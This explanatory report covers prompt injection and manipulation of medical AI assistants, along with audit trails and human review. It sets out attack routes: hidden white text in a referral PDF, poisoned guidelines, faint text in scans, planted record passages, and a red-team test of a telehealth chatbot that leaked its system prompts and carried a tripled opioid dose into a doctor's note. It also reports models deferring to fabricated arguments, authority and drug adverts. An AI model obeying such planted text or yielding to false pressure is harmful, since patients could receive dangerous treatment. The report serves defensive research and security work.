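# Prompt security, audit trails and human review for AI assistants in healthcare and other high-trust professions

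## What do these assistants do, and what can go wrong?

AI assistants are products built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. They answer questions, summarise documents, draft letters and recommend courses of action for professionals, patients or clients. Some, called agents, can also act through other software, for instance by ordering a test or sending a message. Medicine has adopted these products quickly. Similar products influence decisions in finance, law, policing and hiring, and they share the medical products' weaknesses because they use the same kind of model.

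### What clinicians use them for

Much of what these assistants do is paperwork. An assistant can turn a recording of a patient's visit into a draft note, which the doctor corrects and files in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a care provider keeps patients' charts. Before a visit, it can summarise years of a patient's chart in one page. Assistants also draft discharge instructions, replies to patients' messages, and the authorisation requests that US insurers require before paying for certain treatments.

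Decision support is closer to practicing medicine. A clinician asks which drug suits a patient with failing kidneys, and the assistant answers, often citing guidelines. Other assistants chat with patients without a clinician in the conversation. In one US state, an assistant already renews prescriptions rather than just drafting them.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. According to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% had brought at least one such use into their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The shares for single tasks have all gone up since 2024:

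| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Visit notes, charts and billing codes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

AI adoption is less advanced in insurance authorisation. Among physicians who thought the task relevant to their work, 43% already used AI for it or expected to by the end of 2026.

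These figures are probably low by now. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than half of US physicians told Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors, that they use AI every day. Usage logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory, also suggest that use has grown. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to notice a bad answer.

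### How the input is put together

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anything it needs about this patient, this hospital or the previous question has to be in the input, so the assistant's software assembles a new input every time. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a new patient's referral and a suggested prescription. The software gathers:

1. The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the product's maker gives the model before any user speaks to it. It sets out the assistant's job, its limits and the tools it can call.
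2. The doctor's message, with any earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies.
3. Documents that look relevant, such as a guideline or past notes. Fetching them and adding them to the input is retrieval.
4. Tool results, meaning whatever comes back when the model calls another program, such as the laboratory system.

The fourth part can grow as the work goes on. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. These steps may repeat several times for one question from the doctor.

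A typical request is a sequence of messages that the software tags as system, user or assistant, according to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), and some model suppliers add a developer tag that ranks between system and user. The person typing sees only the conversation. The notation in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) has a separate tag for structured tool results but also allows tool results under the user tag. A laboratory value or a fetched web page may therefore carry the same tag as the doctor's own words.

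The tags are also supposed to indicate rank. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which the system prompt outranks the user's message and the model should treat tool output as information and never obey it. But the model receives the tags and their contents as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and nothing in the model enforces the order. Training makes a model more likely to follow the system prompt than a sentence in a fetched document, but this tendency can fail.

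Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, David C thinks. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the cure that worked for a similar-looking problem in databases. Attackers typed commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database can never run the value. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so there is nowhere to separate instructions from data. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, compares language models to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so people could work the switch by whistling into the phone. The phone system ended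 this in the 1980s by moving its signals to a separate channel, which language models don't have.

Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style had more effect than its tag on how models internally represented its source. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran the classifiers on text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. If the tag determined the result, the probability of "tool" should have been near 100%. It was between 9% and 20%, depending on the model, and most of the rest went to "user".

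### Attacks, mistakes and misuse

Prompt injection takes advantage of this by placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its proper instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in material that the model reads. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application. The recruiter's assistant is supposed to score the CV against the requirements, but it follows the hidden instruction and approves the applicant.

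*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a collection of medical test cases, describes an attack on clinical assistants. An attacker plants instructions in a document such as a guideline update. The assistant retrieves the document and then recommends a wrong dose or plays down an emergency. Instructions written in clinical language resemble a genuine recommendation, and the resulting answer can be polite and well organised but wrong. The doctor who asked the question has not been careless, and may have no reason to open the source document.

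OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. But few incidents have been recorded so far, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking is based more on what practitioners expect, and on tests in which such attacks often work, than on recorded harm.

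Jailbreaking is when a user persuades a model to break its rules, though people often use the term as a synonym for prompt injection. For example, a patient might jailbreak a clinic's chatbot by persuading it to recommend doses when its system prompt leaves that to a pharmacist. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* describes jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as leaking confidential data. The two overlap when a user gets past the rules by typing something that imitates a higher-ranking instruction. In an indirect injection, however, the user is usually the victim.

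Models can also give harmful advice when no one is attacking them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools. The test used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them, and a panel of 29 physicians rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if someone had applied it without checking. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system did better than inaction on this measure, and the clinical tools did best.

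In over 80% of the severe errors, the system left out a test or treatment that the patient needed. Such omissions are hard to spot when checking a draft because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there. All the models also did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

Staff can also misuse AI tools, even when no hostile text or medical mistake is involved. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 incident in Ontario in which a meeting bot joined a call between hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. Unapproved tools seem to be common. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in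 the result, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, and 28% of organisations already had agents in production.

### The referral letter

In an invented case, a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that works inside the EHR. An outside clinic refers an 83-year-old woman who weighs 52 kilograms and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. She needs an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The right prescription is 2.5 milligrams of apixaban twice a day, the reduced dose for someone of her age and weight.

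A referral letter arrives as a PDF. Someone has added white text to the white page, invisible to a human reader and addressed to whatever software processes the file. The assistant retrieves the letter, the patient's latest blood results and the hospital's guideline, then drafts a summary with an order for 10 milligrams twice a day, four times what she should get. The dose doesn't look absurd, because doctors give that much of this drug for the first week after a clot in the leg or lung, and the draft includes a sensible-sounding justification. The doctor, who is running 40 minutes late and has a queue of other drafts to clear, signs the order.

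Suppose a pharmacist queries the dose a week later. The signed order alone can't explain the dose, because a hidden instruction, an ordinary model error, an outdated guideline or a colleague pasting in the wrong patient's notes could each have produced it. To find the cause, the hospital needs the model's whole input: the system prompt, the doctor's request, the blood results, the guideline, and the letter as the software extracted it, including any white text. It also has to ask why a letter from outside could influence an order. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a system only the data and powers its task needs, and an assistant that summarises letters may not need the power to draft prescriptions from them.

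Whether anyone can still answer depends on what the hospital recorded. Each time the assistant runs or acts, the system can write an event record. The ordered set of these records is an audit trail, which an investigator can use to reconstruct the decision. A printout of the letter would be useless as evidence because the white text doesn't show on paper. The hospital would also want the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that it can detect later changes or deletions even if it can't prevent them.

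Human review is a person's check of an AI output, either before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (later review). People often call this arrangement a human in the loop. On paper, the doctor's signature was prior review. The pharmacist's query was later review, and it came a week too late for the first doses. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes that expectation harder to meet, and so do the 40 minutes. EU law spreads the responsibility more widely, with separate duties for the organisation that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer). Here those are the software company and the hospital, and both had relied on one doctor's reading of a draft to check the dose.

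## How do hostile instructions reach an assistant, and how often do they work?

An assistant's software builds each input from several sources, and an attacker needs to control only one of them. The sources differ in who could plant text in them and whose decision that text would influence. Researchers have simulated attacks through most of these sources, and the models often followed the planted text, in some tests nearly every time. How often anyone tries this on a working clinic is much harder to determine.

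### The user's own message

In the simplest case, the attacker is the user. A patient might try to get a drug that the assistant should refuse. The attack would then influence a decision by the patient, or by a doctor who relies on what the assistant passes on. A staff member might try to get records they have no legitimate reason to read. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an overview from October 2026, gives the example of a user who gets a poorly secured assistant to list every patient with HIV.

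An outsider can also change the message after the user has written it. A malicious browser extension could add text to a patient's question before it reaches the model, without the patient seeing the addition. The patient is then the victim, and may have no doctor in the conversation to notice a wrong answer.

Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated this kind of tampering in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which appeared in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran them on three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

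Every dialogue had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint, answered questions and asked for treatment. The model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn, and the patient then asked about safety and then about follow-up. The researchers added the hostile text to the patient's message at the third turn. In the milder scenarios, this text fitted the patient's circumstances and nudged the model towards red ginseng or an opioid. In the most dangerous ones, it included invented studies or guidelines.

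Five clinicians sorted the scenarios by harm. They rated recommending ginseng for high blood pressure as moderate, because it could delay proper care. They rated recommending oxycodone, a strong opioid, as high when the patient had only a bad cough. The "extremely high" class included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36.

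The 94.4% figure covers every harm level, so Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* is wrong to apply it only to the moderate and high-risk cases. The study's abstract gives its other headline figure, 91.7%, as the success rate in the extremely high-harm scenarios, or 33 of 36 dialogues. But the paper lists five such scenarios, and running each three times on three models makes 45 dialogues. The "high" class has four scenarios, which makes 36.

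The refusals fit this reading too. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs, and its other three refusals were in the two cough scenarios, which are classed as high-harm. So the paper has almost certainly swapped the two labels. If so, the rate is 91.7% for the high-harm scenarios and 93.3% (42 of 45) for the extremely high-harm ones. Either way, the more dangerous requests met hardly any more resistance than the milder ones.

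After the patient asked about safety, the models still gave the bad advice at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). Claude 3 Haiku did so in 14 of 36 dialogues, and the other two models did so in 30 and 31. The attack doesn't explain all of this, since the models also made mildly inappropriate recommendations at that turn in 10 of 36 controls in the opioid scenarios.

In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on the three companies' stronger models, this time adding the hostile text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it in four of five. In the fifth, Claude began to accept the injected claim and then corrected itself. Fifteen runs of one scenario show that the attack could work on the best models of the time, but they are not enough to estimate how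 often it would. All three companies have released newer models since.

### Letters and guidelines

The clinic that writes a referral letter, the patient who uploads it, or an intruder in the sender's computers could add hidden text before the assistant reads it. The text would normally reach one doctor deciding about one patient. But it may outlast the letter, because clinicians routinely copy passages from old notes into new ones.

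Hostile instructions in a guideline can reach more people. Anyone who can edit or add a document in the library the assistant searches could influence every clinician whose question brings up that document.

Lee, Jang and Choi compared this route with direct injection in their Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (MPIB, February 2026). Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks, with 644 in the user's message and 582 in a retrieved document. Most of the other cases are harmless or borderline questions, which show, among other things, whether a model refuses too much. The published rates come from a smaller test portion, which works out to 67 direct and 64 retrieval attacks per model.

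Another language model, acting as judge, rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Lee, Jang and Choi reported the share of attacks that led to at least moderate harm (2 or more) and the share that led to severe harm (3 or more). These are the results for four of the 13 models, without added defences:

| Model | Direct: moderate or worse | Direct: severe | Retrieved: moderate or worse | Retrieved: severe |
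|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were equally vulnerable to a poisoned document by the usual measure, which is whether the attack produced any bad answer. But Qwen's answers were severely harmful in 1 of 64 cases, while Llama's were in 24 of the 64.

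The gap arises because hostile text in the user's message usually called for a decision, such as a treatment or a dose, so a model that complied gave dangerous advice. A poisoned document more often changed how the answer framed the evidence or what it cited. A model can comply fully with an instruction to cite a fake guideline and still recommend an acceptable treatment. It can also follow only one sentence of the planted text and still give dangerous advice, if that sentence contains the wrong dose.

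MPIB doesn't measure compliance separately, so it can't show how often each of these happened. Its "attack success rate" is the share of answers with a harm rating of 2 or more. This counts an attack as failed if the assistant obeyed it but the answer was harmless, and as successful if the assistant ignored it but the answer was harmful for another reason.

The absolute rates also need some caution. The software couldn't read over a quarter of the judge's ratings, and the researchers counted those answers as unsafe. When other models rejudged the retrieval cases, they agreed with the first judge on whether the harm was severe only 75% to 78.5% of the time. The 13 models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Medical training didn't reliably protect them, since the models with the most severe harm on both routes were medical ones.

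A later test suggests some improvement. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, ran all 582 retrieval attacks on a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 28.9% of its answers were moderately harmful or worse. They used a different judge, so the comparison with the table is rough.

### Medical images

Medical research on prompt injection began with scans. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues posted their first results, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, in July 2024 and published the final version, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, in February 2025. They wrote that nobody had yet investigated prompt injection in medicine.

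Researchers took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They then tried to get four models to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the hostile text either in the written request or in the image itself, where it could be too faint or small for a person to notice.

The models were poor at finding tumours even without interference, and far worse with it:

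| Model | Missed tumours, no injection | Missed tumours, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text worked about as well as easy-to-read text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of tumours with faint text, compared with 69% when the text was easy to read.

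Hospitals often receive scans from outside imaging centres, sometimes on unprotected discs, so someone at the centre or anyone else who handles the file could add hostile instructions before it reaches the radiologist or cancer specialist. A false report that a scan looks healthy is especially hard for these doctors to catch if they use the assistant to decide which scans to look at first.

These models are now more than two years old, and 18 single images are a small sample. The work is mainly useful as the first evidence that hostile text in a medical image can change a diagnosis. It also included an early test of having one model check another, in which a second copy of the model was told to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This didn't solve the problem in three of the four models.

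### Several models reading the same record

Some experimental systems use a team of models, each playing a specialist, that discuss a case before they decide. In October 2026, Sakib and colleagues used two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, to test whether a team would catch a planted sentence that a single model would miss. MDAgents gives a simple case to one model and a complicated one to a team, while MedAgents has specialists discuss every case until they agree.

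The study used 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each patient's record ended with an added passage that argued for a particular wrong answer. The eight versions of the attack ranged from blunt commands to notes that read like a colleague's opinion. An attack succeeded if it changed a previously correct answer to the attacker's choice.

With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded less often against the multi-agent systems MDAgents (26.8%) and MedAgents (21.7%) than against a single model (28.7%). With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%).

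Voting helps when the agents on a team make different mistakes. Here every agent reads the same poisoned record, so they tend to make the same mistake. When MDAgents ran on Llama without an attack, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records. With the planted passage, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in almost two-thirds of the records, and it was nearly always the answer the attacker had chosen. Discussion is more likely to correct the error when the attack starts with one agent, because the others still have a clean record to use.

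Sakib and colleagues took the records where a model had followed the passage and asked the same model to check that passage against the patient's findings. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these records, and the researchers went on to use this ability in a defence. The failure seems to come more from treating a confident opinion as part of the record than from a lack of medical knowledge.

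Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal. In a test on 100 questions with Qwen, the researchers let an attacker see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. The more effective of two such attacks succeeded in 84% of cases against the single model and 77% against MDAgents. Most benchmarks allow only one attempt, so they may understate what a patient attacker could do. However, these attacks may work less well on real charts, which are much longer than exam questions, because a planted passage would sit among years of notes.

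### A note that one AI writes and another reads

In the teams above, hostile text came from outside and all the models read it at once. An assistant can also pass hostile text on in a summary it writes. Whoever manipulated the first conversation then influences the doctor who reads the summary and any assistant that later uses it as background.

In January 2026, Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, tested a public chatbot that patients were using. The chatbot belonged to Doctronic, a US telehealth company whose AI also renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published that March, the chatbot disclosed about 60 pages of its system prompts. After the testers gave it invented official notices, it repeated false claims about vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and explained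 how to make the drug. It also accepted a false standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, of 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual starting dose.

The tripled opioid dose is the most worrying of these results because it carried over from the chat into the summary written for the doctor. Doctronic's patients talk to the chatbot before they see one of its doctors, and the chatbot writes this summary in the standard format of a clinical note. The tripled dose appeared as the chatbot's own recommendation. A doctor would probably be suspicious of a patient who asked for three times the normal amount of an opioid, but the note makes it seem that the patient asked only for the standard treatment.

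Doctronic's software also stored the note and added it to the system prompt in the same patient's later chats. Most of the manipulation ended with the session, SC Media reported, but the false dose came back in a new conversation without another attack. Text that started as a user's message, which should have low priority, had become part of the system prompt, which should have the highest.

Mindgard reported the problems to Doctronic on January 23. Doctronic's support desk passed the report to an internal team and then closed the ticket. Mindgard wrote that the flaws were still there, and the support desk closed the ticket again.

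The company mainly replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah system takes medications from the patient's records and can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. It works from a list of 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, and it can't change a dose. Separate software checks each request against outside clinical databases, and a human doctor takes over if anything looks odd. Pavelle argued that even if a chatbot says it would triple a dose, that doesn't authorise a prescription.

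Utah's AI policy office also said that the findings didn't reflect the system handling prescriptions in the state. The office said it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had built in several layers of safeguards. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (April 2026), the Utah Department of Commerce added that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

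If the company's description is accurate, its reply is convincing for Utah, because an attacker has little to gain from a system that can only repeat an existing prescription from a short list. The reply is less convincing about the manipulated note. Pavelle also told Axios (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*) that elsewhere in the country a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorising it, but that physician is the person who receives the note. Excluding controlled drugs rules out the OxyContin example, but Mindgard says the same method would work for any medication. Its testers never showed a manipulated note to a doctor, so nobody knows how many doctors would have caught the dose.

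The restrictions also apply to only one product. In October 2026 a Utah company announced that the state had authorised a pilot of its own AI prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). How safe that pilot is against injection will depend on what the company's software can do.

### From simulated attacks to harmed patients

An injection hurts a patient only if four things happen. Someone plants the text, the text reaches the model's input, the model gives dangerous advice because of it, and someone acts on that advice. The overall risk is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the step before.

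The simulations measure only whether an assistant follows hostile text that has already reached it. Lee, Jun and colleagues put hostile text into all 108 attacked dialogues, and no clinician reviewed the answers. MPIB assumes the assistant has already retrieved the poisoned document. Sakib and colleagues say they did not study how the text gets into a record.

An attack with a high success rate can still pose a very small risk if it reaches few requests. For example, an attack that works 94% of the time but reaches one request in a million would produce about one dangerous answer per million requests. An attack that works only 2% of the time, but sits in a popular guideline and reaches one request in 10,000, would produce two. Nobody has published figures from working clinics that would show which example is closer to reality.

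Neither the studies nor the reports about Doctronic identify a patient harmed by an injected instruction. Mindgard's testers used their own accounts and requested no prescriptions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on medical prompt injection, but it is *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a Korea JoongAng Daily story about the JAMA Network Open simulation.

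The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a wrong dose caused by an injected instruction looks like an ordinary mistake unless the hospital has kept the model's input.

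## Can false facts, pressure or advertising bend an assistant's advice without any hidden command?

Some of the passages that Sakib and colleagues planted in patient records stated opinions without giving instructions. A filter against prompt injection searches for instructions to the model, such as a line in a referral letter addressed to the software. Nothing in the sentence "her kidney function is normal" marks it as an attack, because referral letters are supposed to contain sentences like that. To block the sentence when it is false, the filter would need accurate information about her kidney function.

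Separating instructions from data, which solved a similar problem in databases, wouldn't protect against a false laboratory result, because the result would arrive as data and the model would use it as data. A nurse who accidentally copies a result into the wrong chart produces the same input as an attacker who does it on purpose.

### False facts in the record

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a sign on a physical exam or scan, or a medical condition. A model failed a case if it elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining a disease that doesn't exist.

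The models failed in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. The abstract gives 50% to 82% as the range across all the prompts tested, but that range can't include the prompt with the warning, since GPT-4o's rate fell to 23%. Eyal Klang, a senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average rate fell by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half.

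Invented terms are probably among the easier falsehoods to catch, because a model with good medical knowledge could detect that it has no information about the disease, but general knowledge can't show that a genuine test result belongs to another patient. The study counted elaborations, not harmful advice, so its failure rates don't directly measure danger.

Omar and other researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, moved on to false advice in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. They took real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient goes home, and inserted one false recommendation into each. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the altered note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used social media posts and simulated cases. They sent 3.4 million prompts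 to 20 models, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, an editorial on the study. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the hospital's own announcement, counts nine models and more than a million prompts.)

The models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). This bias is usually sensible, because discharge notes are more reliable than social media posts, but it also means that the same false sentence does more damage in a discharge note. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a viewpoint article, calls this problem "clinical language shielding" and reports that the study found existing safety filters couldn't reliably separate true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

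How a claim was argued also affected whether the models accepted it. The team presented each claim once in neutral form and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Most fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to accept it, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, The Lancet reported, and GPT-4o was the least susceptible.

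### A colleague's opinion

GPT-4o did best in both of these studies, but it was one of the worst models when a clinician offered a wrong opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran each case 20 times, using eight models at a total of 21 settings that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering.

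Each model first received the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the same case with a doctor's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version of the list included the right diagnosis, while the misleading version left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

The misleading list lowered the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings. It ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning.

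The models also repeated the bad recommendations, which clinicians had rated by the harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs, and 29.6% in more than half of the runs. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1% of them at least once. A doctor who types in a first opinion and asks for a second may therefore get the first one back, with nothing to show where it came from.

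*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes an opinion persuasive, using 308 multiple-choice questions about common clinical situations. In one test, GPT-4o answered a question and then received a message from a doctor who disagreed and named another option. The researchers varied whether the doctor claimed professional authority and whether the message included an argument. The argument was fabricated when the doctor was wrong and valid when the doctor was right.

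| The doctor's message | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| With a claim of authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| With an argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| With both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The researchers produced the fabricated arguments by telling GPT-4o that a wrong answer was correct and asking it to write a clinician's justification. Anyone with a chatbot could do the same. However, a model may be unusually susceptible to arguments it wrote itself. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the 31.2% may not hold for newer models.

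A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, was still sensitive to rank. When it disagreed with an answer given without an argument, it adopted that answer 3.5% of the time if it came from a medical student and 14.4% of the time if it came from a specialist. Giving some weight to rank is reasonable, since specialists are right more often, but the model's only evidence of who wrote the message is the message itself. Correct answers attributed to a medical student made Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o less accurate than they were when given no opinion.

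Pressure from a group also changed more answers than pressure from one person. One doctor naming a wrong answer changed 1.4% of GPT-4o's right answers, while three doctors agreeing on it changed 22.0% and a hospital review committee changed 24.1%. Adding a statement that the current guideline supported the model's original answer cut all these rates to 1.3% or less. The model never looked up the guideline, so an invented one would presumably have protected the answer just as well.

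The model's stated confidence gives the reader little warning that an answer is wrong. In one test, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that in all nine previous cases the doctor had been right and the model had been wrong. On high-risk questions with strong evidence, its stated confidence then averaged 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

### Drug adverts

Advertising can change an assistant's choice without making the answer wrong. The Mount Sinai group gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advert. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advert and 35% without it. The analysis covered 258,559 responses.

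The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* that the advert shown to the models described the product but didn't ask them to recommend it. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs. In four combinations of model and case, the advert raised the advertised drug's share of choices from 0% to 100%. The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

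The adverts mostly shifted the choice among acceptable treatments, so a reviewer who checks the answer against a guideline will find nothing wrong. The adverts did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Only 29.9% of the free-text answers mentioned the advert. Jeannot reports that answers favouring the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advert's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers.

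This was a simulation with one advert and one question per conversation, and the researchers didn't test specialised medical tools or track what doctors prescribed. But the situation is realistic, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to put adverts in ChatGPT, and OpenEvidence already funds free access with advertising, according to *Are physicians easy prey?*, a blog post by EBSCO, which sells a rival product. Whether such adverts affect the answers depends on whether the software puts them into the model's input or only displays them on the screen. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found two earlier studies of commercial influence or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither showed systematic steering.

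Assistants favour some products over others even without adverts. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models. Several products were usually available for a given disease and active ingredient, but on average one of them was the first choice in 97.5% of cases. The models tended to prefer brand-name drugs to generics, which would raise costs if doctors followed the advice. To detect an advert's effect, a hospital therefore has to compare answers with and without it, as the Mount Sinai researchers recommend.

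Users can counter some of this bias through their prompts, but only if they think to do so. Outside medicine, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding about 30 tokens to the user's prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models tested, but did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. Jeannot similarly advises doctors to ask the model for alternatives and for the reason behind its preference.

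### When the doctor is right

A company can keep adverts out of a model's input without removing anything needed for a patient's care. It can't also exclude doctors' statements, because a doctor has examined the patient and may know that a blood sample was mislabelled or that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. An assistant that treated all such statements as possible manipulation would base its advice on wrong information about the patient.

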